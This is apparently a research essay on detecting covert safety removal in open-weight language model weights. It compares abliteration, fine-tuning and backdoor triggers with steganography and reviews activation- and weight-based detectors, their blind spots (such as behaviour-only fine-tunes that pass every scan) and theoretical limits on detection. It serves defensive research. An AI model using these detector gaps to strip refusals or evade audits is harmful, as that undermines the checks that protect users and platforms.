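# Detecting covert safety removal in model weights: lessons from steganalysis

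## Safety removal, hidden messages and how detectors are judged

A large language model is a program that writes text using several billion numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, but others publish them, so that anyone can download the "open-weight" model, run it on a private machine and change it. Safety removal means altering the weights so that the model no longer refuses harmful requests. The removal is covert when the person who did it, the remover, passes the altered model off as intact. Detectors look for traces of the change in the weights themselves or in the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it reads a request. Researchers in steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images and other media, have studied a similar contest between hiders and detectors for more than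 25 years. They have proved theorems about what a detector can find, and the field's history shows when each side gained ground.

### Refusal and its removal

Developers first train a model to write, then train it to refuse harmful requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of sample answers to guide this later training, while direct preference optimization adjusts the weights directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Both methods store the refusal behaviour in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate component, and anyone who has the weights can change them.

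Most safety removal uses fine-tuning or abliteration. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples until it complies with requests it used to refuse. Abliteration edits out the refusal direction, which is the direction in the model's activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. Some people also merge a stripped model with another one, which blends the two sets of weights. These methods are inexpensive. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the protection from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 in 2024. A stripped model answers plain requests, whereas jailbreaking leaves the weights unchanged and requires the user to word a prompt so that it gets round the refusals.

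A model also keeps working after its safeguards are removed. In Sokhansanj's tests of 20 modified models, 2.6% of the answers were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, so a customer who tried such a model on everyday tasks would probably notice nothing wrong. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared intact and stripped versions of two model families, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on biochemical and cyber tasks. The difference in dangerous capability between the two versions widened as the models grew. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that developers cannot watch for misuse, because the models run on users' own computers without the internet.

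Most reasons for altering a model have nothing to do with safety. People fine-tune models for a task or a language, merge them to combine their strengths, and quantize them, which means storing the weights at lower precision so they fit on a smaller machine. These benign edits are a major reason to publish weights. A platform that rejected every altered model would therefore lose most of its usefulness, even though it would catch every case of safety removal.

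### What the counts of stripped models measure

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, cites Sokhansanj's census to show the scale of the practice. Hugging Face, the main public platform for model files, hosts 8,608 safety-modified repositories (folders in which accounts publish models), and modified models comply with 74–80% of unsafe requests, against 19% for the originals. These figures come from samples of very different sizes.

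The compliance rates come from 20 modified and five unmodified models, each of which answered 50 prompts. The "74–80%" range combines results from two versions of the same study. The rates were 74.1% for modified models and 18.8% for unmodified ones in the September 2025 preprint, and 80.0% and 19.2% in the journal article a month later. These figures count partial compliance as compliance. Rates varied considerably among the modified models, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, and one unmodified model, a small DeepSeek release, complied with 39% of the prompts. None of this is enough to explain the gap of roughly 55 to 60 points between the two groups, but it would be rash to assume that the 80% rate holds across all 8,608 repositories.

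The count could be too high or too low. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", but also for "roleplay", which brings in models tuned for fiction that may still refuse as before. Many entries are also copies, and one account held 1,593 of the repositories, or 18.5%.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a newer count, separates originals from copies. 10a Labs used a language model to sort 17,727 candidates and kept 12,360, covering January 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original stripped models, 8,164 were compressed repackagings of such models, and the rest were merges and datasets. Releases of originals rose from about 89 a month before November 2025, when a tool that automates safety removal came into use, to about 338 a month afterwards.

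These numbers are small compared with the whole platform. Hugging Face held over two million models when Sokhansanj collected the data, and the 43.1 million downloads in the census are not far above the 38.4 million for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

For detection, how both teams found their models matters more than the totals. They searched mainly by how publishers labelled their models, and 10a Labs added the full output of 15 producers already known for stripped models, so both teams counted advertised removal. A platform can act on advertised removal with a search box and a policy, without a detector. Acting may achieve little, though, since 10a Labs found that each original has on average 2.4 repackaged copies, often under other accounts. A covertly stripped model carries an ordinary name, so both searches miss it. Neither count estimates how many such models exist, and the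 true number could be close to zero or quite large. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of stripped models in cybercrime, identifies large-scale discovery as the biggest barrier to research on them.

### Where a detector would be needed

A model whose safety training has been covertly removed can reach a user by several routes. The remover may upload it under the original model's name or describe it as a harmless fine-tune. An attacker may swap the original file for an altered copy in a registry or during the download. An insider may edit the weights of a model that a company already runs. Messenger designed a scanner for all of these cases, and also for developers who deploy a stripped model by accident.

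One simpler check is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file that change if even one weight changes. If a user expects an exact copy of a published file, comparing hashes shows whether they have one, without any statistical test. But as Messenger points out, the hash also changes when somebody quantizes the model or converts its format. More than half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's census contain files in a format made for consumer hardware, usually compressed. For models like these, a mismatch is normal and doesn't show whether the edit was benign.

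The other check is to ask the model for something harmful and see what it does. Messenger argues that such testing is slow, cannot cover every kind of harm, and is easy to evade, because a model can pass a known set of test prompts and still comply with others. The first objection is the weakest, because Messenger reports that the 20-prompt test took two to three minutes per model. The last objection matters most, and it could also apply to detectors that examine weights and activations.

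A model can also comply with harmful requests without having been altered. Messenger's example of a mislabelled model is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which complied with 95% of harmful test prompts although its label describes a standard instruction-tuned model. That model is the French company Mistral's own release, and it refused very little to begin with. Flagging it as permissive is useful, but doesn't show that anyone removed its safeguards.

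### The prisoners' problem

Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas cryptography hides its content. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces the scientific study of steganography to a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons told in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape. They may exchange letters, but a warden reads every one and will put both of them in solitary confinement at the first sign of a cipher, so they have to hide their plans inside letters that look innocent. The story represented a real problem that was secret at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each had to worry about what else the other's equipment might smuggle out.

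The cover is the innocent object before anything is hidden in it, and the payload is what the hider puts in. In digital work the cover is usually an image. Each pixel of an eight-bit grey image is a number from 0 to 255, and a change of one step is invisible to the eye, so the last binary digit of every pixel can carry one bit of a message. Anderson and Petitcolas note that an alert third party can easily detect this simple scheme. An object's statistics can reveal hidden changes even when it looks untouched, which is why weight inspection is worth trying on a model that converses normally.

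In steganalysis, the warden tries to decide whether an object has a hidden payload, but need not read the message. Böhme (2010), in *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis*, lists what makes a cover suitable. It must be large compared with the payload, people must have ordinary reasons to send such things, and the warden must be unable to work out what the innocent version would have been. A file with the digits of π fails the last requirement, however long it is, because the warden can calculate the digits and compare. Model weights do well on size and ordinary use. They also do well on the last requirement, because nobody can compute in advance what training will produce, unless the warden has a trusted original to compare them with.

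The proposed correspondence between the two fields runs as follows.

| In steganography | In covert safety removal |
|---|---|
| Cover: the innocent object before hiding | The original weights, as the developer released them |
| Payload: the hidden message | The changed behaviour: the model no longer refuses |
| Warden: reads everything that passes | The platform that hosts the model, or a user who checks it |
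| Distortion: a number the hider minimizes as a stand-in for how detectable the changes are | The visible trace that the edit leaves in weights or activations |

This is a hypothesis to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt it. The prisoners' message has a length in bits and a recipient with a secret key, but a stripped model has neither, so a theorem that depends on either may not apply to it. Results from steganalysis also need to be read with care. *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*, a position paper by researchers in the field, concedes that most published results, including its authors' own, hold under laboratory conditions.

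### How to score a detector

A warden can miss a hidden message or accuse an innocent letter-writer. A detector's detection rate is the share of altered objects it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unaltered objects it flags. Either rate means little without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

Most detectors produce a score and flag anything above a threshold that the user picks. Suppose a detector scores nine models. The four altered models score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five intact ones score 7, 5, 4, 1 and 0. At a threshold of 5.5, the detector flags three altered models and one intact one, so its detection rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 eliminates the false positive but reduces the number of altered models detected from three to two. Lowering it to 2 flags all four altered models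 but also three intact ones.

Researchers often want a single number that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually choose the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen altered object scores higher than a randomly chosen intact one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one altered and one intact model. The altered model scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/20, or 0.80.

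A platform can't always learn what it most needs to know from AUROC alone. A second detector might give its highest score to one of the intact models and rank the other four below all the altered ones. It would also get 16 of the 20 pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.80. But if the platform allows no false accusations, the first detector still finds half of the altered models and the second finds none. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats a ban on false accusations as an important special case, which somebody might impose on the warden to protect innocent users, and remarks that false accusations usually get less attention than misses. The two detectors differ on a measure Böhme lists, the false positive rate at a detection rate of 50%, which is zero for the first and 20% for the second.

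By Böhme's definition, a hiding method in steganalysis is "broken" once a detector does better than random guessing, so a reliable AUROC of 0.55 would be enough. That standard is sensible for designers of hiding methods, who want no leak at all, but a platform could hardly take down a model on such evidence.

### What would make detection durable

All these measures describe how a detector performs at the time of the test, on the altered models in the test set. The larger question is whether detection can be a durable safeguard against covert safety removal, meaning one that remains effective after the people it targets have learned how it works and adjusted. In steganography, the hider faces a similar demand. Under a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs stated for ciphers in 1883, the prisoners must assume that the warden knows their method and lacks only the key. With safety removal, it is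 the detector that must withstand an opponent who knows its method, so the test is an adaptive remover, who takes the detector into account before uploading anything.

Time can also help those trying to detect safety removal. Anderson and Petitcolas worried that a copyright mark hidden in a 1997 recording would have to withstand the technology of 2047. A stripped model on a public platform is exposed in the same way, because the platform can rescan the old file whenever a better detector becomes available. By then, people may have been using the model for years.

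## How current detectors examine a model

The detector's measurements determine what someone removing a model's safeguards would have to hide. Messenger's scanner runs the suspect model on test prompts and measures its activations. WeightWatch starts from the weights, and a newer audit combines both approaches. Detectors that examine weights usually need a reference model, the trusted original that the suspect model supposedly comes from. Nothing suggests that the people who made the test models described here were trying to evade these detectors.

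### Measuring activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that work like the coordinates of a point. In a model with safety training, the points for harmful requests tend to lie apart from those for harmless ones. Messenger's scanner, AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), measures how far apart these two groups are.

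The scanner runs the suspect model on 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests that a model should refuse. The two prompts in a pair are as similar as possible apart from the harm. One asks how to build an explosive device at home, for example, and its partner asks how to build a birdhouse. For each prompt, the scanner records the activation at the last token, when the model has read the whole request. It subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, which gives a direction. It then measures how far each activation extends along that direction, so that a single number replaces the long list, and computes:

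separation = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread within the two groups. If the harmful prompts average 10, the harmless ones average 2 and the spread is 2 in both groups, the separation is (10 − 2)/2 = 4. The scanner repeats this for layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the layer with the largest separation.

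The scan without a reference model uses fixed thresholds. A separation above 3.5 is a pass, one between 2.0 and 3.5 is a warning, and anything lower is critical. The verdict is based on the lowest separation among the three concepts. If a reference is available, the scanner also compares the two models' directions. It requires a cosine similarity above 0.8 and a separation within 20% of the reference's. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The scanner needs only the reference's stored measurements, which take up about 50 kilobytes, so the user does not have to download the original model. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

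Messenger tested 14 models with one to nine billion parameters: seven instruction-tuned models, which had been trained to follow instructions, two base models without that training, two abliterated models, and three "uncensored" fine-tunes. On the harmful-content prompts, six of the instruction-tuned models had separations between 4.5 and 8.4, while the seventh, Mistral's permissive release, had a separation of 1.4. The base models scored 0.5 and 0.7, and two fine-tunes from the Dolphin series scored 1.3 and 1.4. The other three stripped models were harder to tell from intact ones, and Messenger used the differences to define four classes of modification.

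| Class | Example | Separation on harmful content | Refusal direction | Scan without a reference | Comparison with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent | Dolphin; base models | Below 1.5 | Very different or absent | Detects it | Detects it |
| Abliteration that collapses the separation | Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3, against 5.7 for the original | Similarity as low as 0.30 | Gives a warning | Detects it |
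| Abliteration that preserves the separation | Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.5, against 4.7 for the original | Similarity as low as 0.70 | Misses it | Detects it, according to Messenger |
| Fine-tuning that changes only behaviour | DarkIdol, from Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5, against 5.7 for the original | Essentially unchanged | Misses it | Misses it |

DarkIdol is the most troubling case, because it complied with 97% of harmful test prompts. Its activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but it answers both. Messenger measured this separation at every layer from 20% to 90% of the depth and never found a value below 4.0, so choosing a different layer would not have helped detect the model. DarkIdol's makers have not published their training procedure. Messenger concludes that detecting such a model probably requires testing its behaviour or examining how it produces its output.

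The result for Gemma is weaker than the table suggests. At the layer where the original Gemma separates the prompts best, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%. Both values are within the scanner's limits, so under the rule as written, the model would pass at that layer and fail only at others.

### How far to trust the activation scan

Messenger originally chose the thresholds by looking at the same 14 models, which can make them look more accurate than they are. To correct for this, Messenger used leave-one-out cross-validation, setting aside one model at a time, recalculating the thresholds from the other 13 and classifying the model left out. This classified 10 of the 14 models correctly, or 71%. The abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol were clear misses. The abliterated Llama counted as an error only because the scan rated it critical instead of giving a warning,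 which would make little difference to a platform. The last error was Mistral's unaltered but permissive release, which the scan rated critical.

The measurements are also imprecise. Messenger resampled the 16 prompt pairs 1,000 times to see how much the separation depends on the choice of prompts. The median width of the 95% confidence intervals was 3.4, almost as large as the pass mark of 3.5. Of the 42 intervals, one for each combination of model and concept, 26 included the pass mark. The scores also tend to be too high, because the scanner picks the direction that best separates the prompts it is given. One small Llama model scored 8.4, above its own interval of 3.6 to 8.0. Messenger recommends using the bottom of the interval, but that would put four more of the seven instruction-tuned models below the pass mark.

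Models with lower separation tended to have higher compliance across the 14 models, with a correlation of −0.55, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But when Messenger compared only the models' rank order, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

The 14 models included no harmless fine-tunes or merges of an instruction-tuned model, so the test doesn't measure how often the scanner would flag such models. Messenger did check quantization on one Llama model. Storing its weights at four-bit precision changed the separation by at most 4.4%, far too little to change how the scanner classified the model.

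### Reading the weight difference

DarkIdol's activations look much like the original's, but its weights must differ, or it would behave in the same way. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, introduced WeightWatch, which starts from the weight difference. Subtracting a fine-tuned model's weights from the reference model's, matrix by matrix, isolates what the fine-tuning changed. (Zhong and Raghunathan subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the signs but makes no difference to the method.)

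A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Mathematicians can write any matrix, including a weight difference ΔW, as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation extends along an input direction v, multiplies the result by a singular value σ, and adds that amount along an output direction u. The directions v and u are called singular vectors. The pieces are ordered from largest singular value to smallest, so u₁ is the direction along which the edit can change the matrix's output most. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values.

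Zhong and Raghunathan give a simplified example of why training might leave only a few large pieces. If a developer trains a matrix on a single input v, every training step adds a change with v as its only input direction, so the sum of any number of steps is still one piece, with rank 1. Real fine-tuning uses many examples, but those that teach the same new behaviour may well push the weights in similar directions.

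In each layer, WeightWatch takes the 20 largest output directions from each of two matrices. One matrix ends the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the other ends the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The outputs of both go directly into the activation that the next layer receives.

The tool then monitors the model while people use it. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations in ordinary traffic. If a new conversation falls outside the range for any direction, the tool flags it and widens the range to include it. The newest of n ordinary samples has a 1/n chance of giving the lowest value for a direction and the same chance of giving the highest, so one direction causes a false alarm with probability 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions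 and 50,000 samples, this bound is 4%.

The models in the main experiments had a backdoor that made them stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tried nine combinations of training method and trigger type. WeightWatch flagged at least 99.8% of the triggered completions in seven of them and 93% in another, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, although the paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100%. When they repeated that training with different triggers, the rate rose only to 70%.

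WeightWatch was also tested on three models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. It flagged 91% of the completions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of those on harmful content in another, but only 36% of those on hazardous biology and computer security in the third. The false positive rates were at most 1.8%.

All these rates are shares of prompts or completions, not of models. WeightWatch can stop a conversation when someone uses a trigger, but a platform that has just received a file needs to judge the file itself. Safety removal also needs no trigger, since a stripped model complies with any harmful request. If the traffic used to set the normal range already includes such requests, the tool may treat the model's answers to them as normal.

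In another experiment, closer to what a platform needs, Zhong and Raghunathan ran about a million transcripts through three popular instruction-tuned models and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. A language model then described what each set had in common. Refusal appeared in 5.5% of the descriptions for Llama, 5.4% for Qwen and 1.6% for OLMo. Emoji appeared in far more of the descriptions for Qwen than for the other two, and in a follow-up test Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. An auditor can therefore use the directions to learn something about what training changed. Large directions related to refusal in a supposedly harmless fine-tune would be grounds for suspicion, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the edit had weakened or strengthened refusal.

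WeightWatch works less reliably without a reference model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the weights alone, detection ranged from perfect for some models to nearly random for others. They also acknowledge that it is not robust against an adversary who knows how it works.

### Combining the two signals

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines an activation signal and a weight signal into one score for a whole model. The audit takes a suspect model and a trusted reference model, and reports the score with its two components so a reviewer can see which one caused a flag.

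The activation signal is the activation gap ratio. Using 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, Hurtado finds the refusal direction at each layer of the reference model. A model's gap is the distance along that direction between its average harmful activation and its average harmless one, averaged over roughly the middle third of the layers. The ratio is:

ρ = gap of the suspect model / gap of the reference model

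If the gap is 10 in the reference and 2 in the suspect, ρ is 0.2. ρ is near 1 for an intact model and falls towards 0 as an edit removes refusal. Hurtado's ratio always uses the original direction, whereas Messenger's scan without a reference calculates a direction from the suspect model, which may differ from the one refusal originally depended on.

The weight signal is the rank-one energy fraction, the share of the weight difference that its largest piece accounts for:

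E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

Suppose a weight difference has the singular values 3, 1 and 1. The fraction is 9/(9 + 1 + 1), or about 0.82, so one direction dominates the edit. With five equal singular values, it would be 0.20. The formula uses squares because the sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. Hurtado averages the fraction over the same two kinds of matrix that WeightWatch uses, again in the middle layers.

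Ordinary abliteration scores high on this measure because it removes the part of each matrix's output that lies along one refusal direction. The weight difference therefore has only one output direction, and so only one piece. Hurtado measured a fraction of 1.0 for an abliterated Qwen3 model.

To add the two signals, Hurtado first puts them on a common scale. The z-score of a value is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average in a comparison population. The combined score is:

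s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

The gap ratio has a minus sign because a low ratio is suspicious. Suppose ρ averages 0.7 in the population with a standard deviation of 0.25, and E₁ averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A suspect model with ρ = 0.2 and E₁ = 0.8 then scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

### Results on stripped models and benign edits

Hurtado collected a registry of 273 models but, with only one workstation, could fully process just 71. A separate language model judged whether each of the 71 gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts. Hurtado excluded 14 that still refused, leaving 57 stripped models. The test also included 37 benign edits: 26 fine-tunes, nine merges and two instruction-tuned models. A second judge, from a different model family, agreed with the first on 55 of the 59 models whose answers Hurtado had saved.

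Hurtado also ran Messenger's scanner on these models. To get the held-out rates, Hurtado set the threshold using all but one model family, tested it on the family left out, and repeated this for each family.

| Detector | AUROC | Held-out detection rate | Held-out false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Activation gap ratio alone | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Rank-one energy fraction alone | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
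| Messenger's comparison with a reference | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Messenger's scan without a reference | not reported | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The combined score does better because its two signals tend to fail on different models. Some removal tools edit several directions at once, but Hurtado's ratio tracks only one, so the ratio can stay high after such an edit. The ratio is also less reliable for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Whether these models refuse may be determined during those steps, after the audit has measured the activations. In both cases the edit changes the weights along only a few directions, so the energy fraction stays high.

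The energy fraction also rises for some edits unrelated to refusal, and the gap ratio helps to rule those out. In Hurtado's results, a gap ratio below 0.5 flagged 63% of the stripped models and 14% of the benign edits, while an energy fraction of at least 0.5 flagged 90% and 22%. With the threshold that worked best on the whole set, the two signals together caught 53 of the 57 stripped models and flagged five of the 37 benign edits. The four missed models were ordinary abliterations, not the multi-direction edits or reasoning models for which the gap ratio is less reliable.

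Most of the stripped models in the registry were abliterated, but the weight signal may also detect safety removal by fine-tuning. Hurtado fully fine-tuned six Qwen models, and the energy fraction stayed high even as they became uncensored.

### What else sets off the weight signal

Two of the nine merges triggered false alarms, compared with three of the 26 benign fine-tunes. A merge brings in changes from another model, and if a few directions dominate those changes, the weight difference can look like that of an abliterated model. Hurtado describes merges as the most aggressive low-rank benign edits in the set. This is a reasonable explanation for the higher rate, but the counts are weak evidence that merges are more likely than fine-tunes to trigger false alarms. One fewer false alarm would have cut the rate for merges from 22% to 11%, about the same as the rate for fine-tunes.

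An edit that strengthens refusal causes the same problem. Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again. It then refused every harmful test prompt, compared with 12% for a version without the extra training, yet its energy fraction was 1.0. This happens because squaring the singular values discards whether the edit added or removed something, and the fraction does not depend on what the main direction means. Hurtado also edited out a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. The model refused as before, and the fraction was again 1.0.

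For edits like these, only the gap ratio can indicate that refusal is intact. None of the 37 benign edits was intended to make a model refuse more, so the reported false positive rate is optimistic, as Hurtado concedes. The benign set also included no quantized models, although compressed copies make up much of what people upload.

The sample is small. The false positive rate of 0.11 amounts to about four of 37 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.22. The interval for the detection rate is 0.81 to 0.96. The advantage over the energy fraction alone is also uncertain, since the 0.04 difference in AUROC has an interval of 0.005 to 0.09. The four held-out families are Qwen, Llama, Gemma and a set of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so they are not fully independent.

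Hurtado therefore recommends using the audit to choose models for human review, not to reject them automatically. On a large platform, reviewers would still face many false alarms. The audit also fails if the uploader supplies a false reference model, or if someone trains a model specifically to evade both signals.

### Newer detectors

Several months after Hurtado's paper, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, presented TRACE, a detector that can use weights alone to determine whether fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests or to refuse them. For each original model, the auditor first fine-tunes reference copies, training some to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and others on ordinary tasks such as mathematics. The auditor averages the weight changes from the harmful fine-tunes to get a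 typical harmful change, C, and averages the rest, giving refusal and ordinary training equal weight, to get a typical non-harmful change, N. TRACE then finds the non-negative amounts of C and N that best reproduce the suspect model's weight change. The score is C's share of the total. If the best fit is 0.2 of C and 0.6 of N, the score is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

Bao and colleagues trained 760 models from four originals with seven to eight billion parameters, varying the share of harmful training examples from 0 to 100%. The score had rank correlations of about 0.99 with that share. They also trained pairs of models on identical prompts, teaching one to comply with the harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. TRACE distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.99, a distinction the energy fraction cannot make. Eight reference fine-tunes per group were enough to distinguish models with 10% harmful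 training examples from those with none at an AUROC of at least 0.97. For two of the four originals, four per group were enough.

In four test settings, TRACE had AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00, while an adapted version of WeightWatch had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66. The comparison probably understates how well WeightWatch works, because Bao and colleagues applied it to different matrices from the ones it normally reads. They also trained their harmful and harmless models in similar ways, so the shape of the weight change may have done little to distinguish them. Hurtado's stripped and benign models came from many sources and were made in much more varied ways. This makes Hurtado's test closer to what a platform would face, but the matched pairs of Bao and colleagues give better evidence that the score reflects harmful training. Neither result shows how TRACE would perform on abliterated models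 from a public platform.

Another approach is to check only whether the model is still the original. Coslett (2026), in *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure*, treats a stripped model as one that has lost its identity, even if its name and the credentials of the system that runs it remain valid. Stripped models from two families deviated from their originals by 7.6 to more than 2,300 times the acceptance threshold of Coslett's instrument. Margins this large would help someone who expects an exact copy. A platform that accepts fine-tunes has a harder problem, because a benign fine-tune also differs from the original. Outsiders may also find the result hard to check, since the instrument is proprietary and Coslett has applied for patents on it.

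A detector can separate permitted changes from suspicious ones by comparing an edit with its stated purpose. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gives a language model a short brief on what a fine-tune should change and a one-page summary of the weight difference. A script writes the summary by calculating which words the edit makes the model favour. The study tested for backdoors rather than general safety removal. When a trigger appeared, the backdoored models wrote code that contacted the wrong internet address. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes and seven of 320 clean ones (2.2%). This false positive rate is more precise than Hurtado's because the clean set is almost nine times as large, but all the fine-tunes came from one small model with 270 million parameters. When the brief allowed the change of address, the language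 model flagged one of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes.

But a simple rule-based script given the same page did almost as well, and the method failed completely on 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that modify a model without retraining all of it. The language model did better when the weight summary was replaced with a comparison of the words that the original and altered models favoured on six example tasks. It then flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters.

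## Mathematical limits on detecting hidden changes

Every detector described so far measures a specific property, such as the gap along the refusal direction or the shape of the weight difference. If one finds nothing, a better detector might still find a change. Steganography has a theory that covers all possible detectors. In this theory, innocent and altered objects are samples from two probability distributions, and the distance between the distributions limits how well any detector can tell the objects apart.

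### Cachin's bound on every detector

Cachin measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, written D. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent sender produces the object x, and Q(x) the probability that a hider produces it. Then:

D = sum over all objects x of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a hiding system ε-secure if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero.

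For example, suppose an innocent sender tosses a fair coin once, while the hider tosses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. D is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. The best detector flags heads. Its detection rate is 60% and its false positive rate is 50%, so the gap between them is 0.1.

For any detector and any kind of object, the gap has this limit:

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ √(D/2)

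With D = 0.02, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, which the coin detector almost exactly reaches.

The proof has two steps. However complicated a detector is, it turns each object into one of two verdicts, flagged or not flagged. By a result that Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, calls the information processing theorem, processing objects can never increase the KL divergence between their distributions. The divergence between the verdicts on innocent objects and the verdicts on altered ones is therefore at most D. If a is the false positive rate and b is the detection rate, this means:

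a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ D

The second step is to show that the left side is at least 2(b − a)², which is Pinsker's inequality. The left side is zero when b equals a. As b rises above a, the left side grows at the rate (b − a)/(b(1 − b)). Since b(1 − b) is at most 1/4, this rate is at least 4(b − a), and adding up the growth from a to b gives at least 2(b − a)². So 2(b − a)² ≤ D, and rearranging gives the limit on the gap.

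At low false positive rates, the inequality from the first step is much stricter than the simple limit. With D = 0.02 and a false positive rate of 1%, the simple limit allows a detection rate of up to 11%, but the inequality caps it at about 4.4%. In the special case Cachin singled out, where the warden may never accuse an innocent person, the detection rate can be at most 1 − e^(−D), or about 2%.

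More training data or a faster computer can't get a detector past these limits. Detectors with limited computing power face further limits, which rest on different assumptions. The bound is useful only when D is small, because once D reaches 2, the limit on the gap is 1, which rules out nothing. Knowing that D is large also doesn't show how to build a good detector.

### Perfect hiding

If D is zero, every detector's detection rate equals its false positive rate, so the warden can do no better than guess, even after collecting more objects. The hider can therefore use a thousand covers as safely as one, and the amount they can hide grows in proportion to the covers' total size. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) gives the maximum as the entropy of the cover source, which measures how random the covers are.

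Perfect hiding is easy with the right covers. If people routinely sent each other long strings of fair coin tosses, a hider could send an encrypted message instead, because well-encrypted text looks like coin tosses. For other covers, Ker describes two methods that work in theory. If the hider knows the exact distribution of the covers, they can produce objects that match it. Otherwise, they can keep drawing innocent covers until some happen to encode the message, but this takes a lot of work and the message has to be very short.

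The first method fails for real media because nobody knows the exact distribution. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixels, so there are far too many possible images to estimate the probability of each from examples. Any estimate from a finite collection of photographs will almost certainly differ from the true distribution. Böhme argues that the true distribution may be unknowable, because photographs record the world and are not the output of a mathematical formula. According to Filler, every system designed for real digital images up to 2011 was imperfect, meaning that D was above zero.

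Filler also worked out which covers would make a hiding method perfect if the method alters each element independently. For the scheme that replaces the last binary digit of each pixel, the pixels would have to be independent of each other, and values that differ only in that digit, such as 100 and 101, would have to be equally common. Photographs don't meet these conditions. F5 hides messages in JPEG files by moving numbers towards zero. Its only suitable cover contains nothing but zeros, which leaves no room for a message.

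### The square root law

When hiding is imperfect, the amount that can be hidden safely no longer grows in proportion to the size of the cover. Ross Anderson suspected this in 1996, reasoning that a warden with more material could estimate its statistics more accurately. The hider would then have to alter a smaller share of it, and "the rate might even tend to zero". Ker later proved that the rate does tend to zero, first for a message spread over many covers.

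Suppose a cover has n independent elements and the hider replaces each one with probability g. For independent elements, the total KL divergence is the sum of the divergences of the individual elements, so D is n times the divergence of one element. That divergence is zero when g is zero, and it can't be negative. Its graph is therefore flat at the bottom, like a bowl, and for small g it rises with the square of g:

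D ≈ n × I × g²/2

I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the bowl curves. It is high when even rare replacements noticeably change an element's distribution, and low when the replacements closely resemble the original values.

To keep D at a chosen level, the hider needs g = √(2D/(nI)). The expected number of replacements is n times g:

permitted number of changes = √(2Dn/I)

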